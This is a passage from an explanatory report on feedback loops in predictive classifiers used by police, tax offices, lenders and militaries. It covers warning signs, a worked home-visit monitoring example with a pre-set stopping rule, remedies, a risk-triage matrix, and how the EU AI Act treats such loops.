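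| Records rise where the action is | Incidents climb in patrolled districts while a victim survey stays flat | The survey is too small to pick up a real rise | Divide incidents by patrol hours, and use a larger outside source such as hospital admissions | Simulation: extra records widened the gap between districts in Oakland |
| Precision and the base rate rise together | More flagged people turn out to be offenders, and offending grows overall | An outside cause, such as a recession | Look at flagged people whom nobody acted on | Theory: a programme that creates offenders also raises precision |
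| Acted-on and held-out groups diverge | People with similar scores have different outcomes later | The groups differed at the start, or more people dropped out of one | Compare them before the action, and count who left | Field: audited taxpayers stopped claiming a credit |
| The last score predicts the next label | Among people with the same features, those with higher earlier scores do worse | The score reflects facts missing from the analysis | Use scores that differed by accident, for example through rounding | Field: near-identical Vietnamese hamlets diverged after getting different grades |
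| Retrained models swing or drift one way | Predictions alternate, or keep moving in one direction | Seasons, small samples or outside drift | Retrain on held-out people only and see if the pattern remains | Simulation: a standard rule in the Kenyan study was still swinging after 1,000 rounds |
| Features shift soon after the action | Calls, travel or answers on forms change within days | A holiday, or a change in recording | Compare with unexposed people on the same days | Field: people near drone strikes in Yemen travelled further |
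| Reporting or cooperation falls | Fewer reports, tax returns or replies | There is less to report | Ask victims in a survey whether they told the police | Field: audited taxpayers stopped filing returns |
| Trouble rises nearby or in another form | Incidents fall at the target and rise next door | A wider crime wave | Compare with distant places, or vary the share of places treated | Field: property crime appeared to move to nearby streets in Bogotá |
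| The acting agency sets the labels | Almost nobody it acts on ever appears as a mistake | The agency really is that accurate | Have outsiders relabel a random sample | Field: the US military first recorded all five people it killed near El Buur as terrorists |
| No untouched comparison exists | Every flagged case gets the action | The action may be working well | Look for cases the agency missed by accident, or start holding some out | Theory: if scores and features always move together, more data can't separate their effects |

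An agency that sets its own labels or has no untouched comparison group should fix that first, because most of the other checks need both independent labels and an untouched group. If the agency then tested the remaining eight signs at the usual 5% level, it would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent. A single sign is therefore a reason to run the check listed beside it, but rarely a reason to change the system immediately.

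A feedback loop can also run without any warning signs, as with the two programmes that both settled at 25%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a settled model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces would not contradict it.

A successful intervention can also make the classifier look inaccurate. Fybish and Susnjak point out that if an epidemic forecast makes people take precautions, the epidemic may stay small and the public may trust the next forecast less. A fall in precision after launch therefore needs checking as much as a rise does.

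### Four quarters of monitoring

The numbers in this example are invented. A police force in a large city uses a classifier to pick people for unannounced home visits meant to prevent violence. Each quarter, the classifier flags 2,000 people for the first time. The police can visit only 1,000 of them, so they choose by lottery.

Over the next three months, the force counts how many people in each half commit a violent or weapons offence. It separately counts those whom a victim or witness reported. The detectives who link these reports to suspects don't know whom the unit visited.

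The force wants to check the results every quarter. If it stopped the visits whenever the gap between the groups passed the usual two standard errors, the chance of a false alarm over four checks would be about 13%, not 5%. A threshold of 2.4 standard errors keeps that chance at about 5%. The force therefore agrees, before the first visit, to suspend the programme if the visited group has more reported offenders by at least 2.4 standard errors.

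| Quarter | Visited: all recorded offenders | Visited: reported offenders | Held out: reported offenders | Gap in reported offending so far | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 104 | 100 | 0.4 points | 0.3 |
| 2 | 172 | 118 | 98 | 1.2 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 190 | 128 | 101 | 1.7 points | 2.1 |
| 4 | 205 | 135 | 99 | 2.2 points | 3.1 |

In the first quarter, the force records offences by 150 of the visited people and 102 of the held-out people. That gap is more than three standard errors, but almost all of it comes from weapons that officers found during the visits. Reported offences hardly differ between the groups. If the force had applied its rule to all recorded offences, it would have stopped the programme at once, on weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

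By the third quarter the gap in reported offences has reached 2.1 standard errors. Some officers want to stop, but the rule requires them to continue. In the fourth quarter the gap passes the threshold and the force suspends the visits.

Over the year, 485 of the 4,000 visited people and 398 of the 4,000 held-out people had a reported offence. The best estimate is that the visits led 87 more people to offend, with a 95% interval of about 32 to 142. The true figure is probably somewhat below 87, because a programme that stops when a gap looks large tends to stop when chance has exaggerated the gap.

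In a survey of 500 victims, the share who told the police fell from 50% before the programme to 44% at the end of the year, a drop just within what chance could produce. If the drop is real, offending in the held-out group rose even though the share with a reported offence barely changed. Assuming one offence per offender, the share offending would have risen from 20% (10% reported) to 22.5% (9.9% reported). That rise would mean either that crime was increasing for outside reasons or that the visits were also affecting people who never received one.

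A manager without the held-out group would have seen only the first column of counts. Precision appeared to rise from 15% to 20.5%, so the manager would probably have asked for more officers.

The force keeps scoring people after it suspends the visits, but does not act on the scores. It retrains the model only on the held-out people. The next year it tests a letter offering help with work and housing, again choosing who receives it by lottery.

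### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Response | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action creates records | Drop or reweight those records | Less data, sometimes almost none | The remaining reports may be biased too |
| The model learns only about cases it selected | Explore at random | Time spent on low-scoring cases | The random sample is too small to be useful |
| The action harms people | Soften or replace it | Any deterrent effect of the old action | Staff carry on as before |
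| Retraining makes predictions swing | Retrain less often or in smaller steps | Slower response to outside changes | A one-way drift continues, only more slowly |
| Harm is possible but unproven | Set a stopping rule in advance | A chance of stopping a harmless programme | Nobody has the authority to apply it |
| Harm is clear, or nobody can check for it | Withdraw the system | Any benefit it had | Its effects and its data remain |

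Dropping the records that officers generate removes little of the data on burglary but would remove nearly all of it on drug possession. A tax office that dropped every audit closed for lack of a reply would lose about half its results, and the rest would come from people who answer letters. Cleaner data also don't protect the people the interventions target. The police force in the example could train a good model on held-out people and use it to send more harmful visits.

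Random exploration can be slow. In the earlier example with 100 patrols, officers discovered 0.6 incidents per patrol in North and 0.5 in South. Suppose the force assigns ten of those patrols by lottery each day, five to each district, and trains the model only on what those ten find. If discoveries vary as random counts usually do, the force would need about 880 lottery patrols per district, or 176 days, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 small areas instead of two districts, the same comparison between two areas would take 48 years, so the force would have to pool similar areas or accept much less precise estimates.

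Apart from stopping the action, softening or replacing it is the only response that directly changes what happens to people. If a lender replaces a higher interest rate with an easier repayment plan, some of its old data become less useful, because it can't tell from defaults at the higher rate who would default under the new plan. The new plan's effects are also unknown, so the lender needs a separate held-out group to measure them.

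#### Slower retraining

Retraining less often only delays a runaway loop. In the patrol example, North's share reached 97% after 20 rounds, which would take 20 months if the force updates its allocation monthly and 20 years if it does so annually. The delay may be long enough to find the problem, but it also makes the model slower to reflect changes unrelated to the loop.

Retraining in smaller steps can stop predictions from swinging. Fybish and Susnjak describe a version of retraining that penalises large jumps between one model and the next. In the strong preventive programme from the section on theory, the recorded rate was 0.55 − 1.2*p*, and full retraining made predictions swing ever further from the stable value of 0.25. If the agency moves only halfway to the newly recorded rate each time, a prediction of 0.26 becomes 0.249 and then 0.2501, and so settles close to 0.25.

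The same half-steps don't stabilise predictions for the programme that backfires equally strongly, with a rate of 1.2*p* − 0.05. A prediction of 0.26 becomes 0.261, then 0.2621, and keeps climbing. If an agency's predictions settle after it slows retraining, they were overshooting. If they still drift in one direction, a harmful loop is one possible reason.

Averaging several models sometimes works as well. Suppose the recorded rate is 0.50 − *p*. Retraining from 0.40 gives 0.10, then 0.40 again, and keeps alternating, but their average, 0.25, is stable. Farina and Perdomo proved more generally that if the loss is well behaved and the response is no stronger than in this example, averaging the models in a suitable stable mixture gives a single stable model. The guarantee doesn't cover abrupt responses, such as the earlier case where officers go out only if the prediction reaches a cut-off.

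An agency that has cured the swings should still compare acted-on people with held-out ones, since a stable programme can create offenders.

#### Stopping rules and withdrawal

A stopping rule should name the measure, the threshold, the dates of the checks and the person who can halt the programme. It should also settle what happens if the result is still unclear at the end, since an agency that has invested in a system will be tempted to carry on. The rule in the home-visit example kept the visits going through a fourth quarter, in which 36 more visited people than held-out people had a reported offence. A looser rule would have stopped the visits sooner but would also have ended more harmless programmes by mistake. Rules based on quarterly data will not detect a backlash that takes five years to appear.

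Governments sometimes intervene when a system performs badly. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it.

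After an agency withdraws a classifier, staff will make the same decisions some other way, and the new method may create its own feedback loop. For example, ordinary hot spots policing also sends officers to places where officers have recorded crime. Some of the classifier's effects on people also persist, and the altered records stay in the database for the next system to learn from. An agency should label those records before it switches the classifier off.

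If the harm isn't urgent, the agency can first withdraw the system from a random half of its districts. Comparing the two halves would show the system's effects, which the agency may never have been able to measure while the system was running everywhere.

### Triage before launch

Not every classifier needs a held-out group and a stopping rule. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for deciding how much care a system needs, based on strength (how much using the model changes the data it is later trained or tested on) and impact (how serious the consequences of that change are). They give an example for each combination.

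| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Aftershock forecasts | Shop stock forecasts | One-off exploitation of a market flaw |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Risk scores for bail |
| High strength | Characters in a video game | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

Impact here means how much a prediction changes what it predicts, not how important the prediction is in general. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives, but its performative impact is negligible because it doesn't change the hurricane.

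Fybish and Susnjak draw three kinds of advice from the matrix. When strength is low and impact is low or medium, ordinary monitoring for outside drift is enough. When strength is medium or high and impact is low, automatic retraining is acceptable. Whenever impact is high, they advise against automatic retraining and recommend redesigning the system around the intended outcome. Their written definitions leave two cells without advice, the ones with shop recommendations and surge pricing.

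Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a system in a cell is subjective, and their own examples show how easy it is to misplace one. They rate stock forecasts as medium impact because bad forecasts waste food or lose sales, but their definition excludes such ordinary consequences of error. They rate bail scores as medium strength because a judge makes the final decision. But planners in Vietnam also made the final decision, and a hamlet's grade still changed how often it was bombed.

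Tax audits, patrols, arrest lists and air strikes would all reasonably count as high impact, so the matrix can't rank them. It is more useful for screening out harmless cases. It also doesn't show whether an impact is good or bad, so a programme that prevents 150 offences would go in the same cell as one that causes 150.

Simulation can go further than the matrix. In FairSense, a tool from She and colleagues, a developer lists the choices the institution controls, such as the approval threshold for a loan, and the features of the world it doesn't, such as how far a default lowers someone's credit score. The tool simulates each combination repeatedly until the average result is reasonably precise, then ranks the choices and features by how much they affect long-run fairness. She and colleagues argue that the model of the world needn't be accurate for this purpose, because the aim is to learn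 which factors matter enough to measure or monitor.

The earlier recruitment calculation shows how this could work for a programme that acts on 200 people. Suppose the agency doesn't know its classifier's precision or how many people join the group for each wrongful action.

| Precision | 0.5 recruits per wrongful action | 1 recruit | 2 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 fewer members | 40 fewer | 40 more |
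| 90% | 170 fewer | 160 fewer | 140 fewer |

If only wrongful actions produce recruits, the recruitment rate determines whether the group grows at 60% precision but barely matters at 90%. This result justifies concentrating a pilot on measuring precision only if that assumption is right. If every action produces two recruits, the programme with 90% precision adds 220 members. A sensitivity analysis can rank only the possibilities included in it, so the developer should include at least one version in which the action backfires on everybody.

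### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk uses include credit scoring and many applications in education, employment and policing.

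Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the duty as covering only systems that learn online, meaning that they keep updating themselves as new data arrive. On that reading, the duty would not cover the Vietnamese hamlet grades even if a civilian agency used them today, because the probability tables stayed fixed and the feedback loop ran through the advisers' answers. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that staff retrain every few months.

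The same article has a general requirement that high-risk systems be accurate and perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, and Nolte and colleagues think this may cover even a system that doesn't update itself. The Act doesn't define consistent performance. Researchers often measure it by how much accuracy varies over time, and the backfiring programme that settled at 25% would easily pass that test.

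These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. As of December 2026, the dates are as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting individual crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
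| Article 15 for listed uses, such as policing and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private lender whose system is in use before December 2027 will not have to comply unless it significantly changes the design. Under the amended text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even without such changes. A police force could therefore run an existing high-risk system for almost four more years before the feedback-loop duty applies.

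One of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a criminal offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality, for example to list likely future offenders. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglary sites, unless they profile individuals. It also exempts predictions of administrative offences and tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

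The Act's high-risk entry on the risk of offending covers tools that help officers assess a particular person. The Forum says that all systems outside the ban will count as high-risk, but software that only ranks streets may not, because the entry concerns people. If so, the kind of system in which researchers have studied runaway feedback loops most closely could avoid both the ban and the high-risk rules.

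Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About six months later, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum series reported that no authority had announced any action.

The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. One reason, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that public international law already governs military activity. The Act therefore does not require anyone to address feedback loops in a targeting system built and used only for an army, even if the system often learns from its own strikes. The Act does apply if a company sells the same phone-tracking software to an army and a police force.
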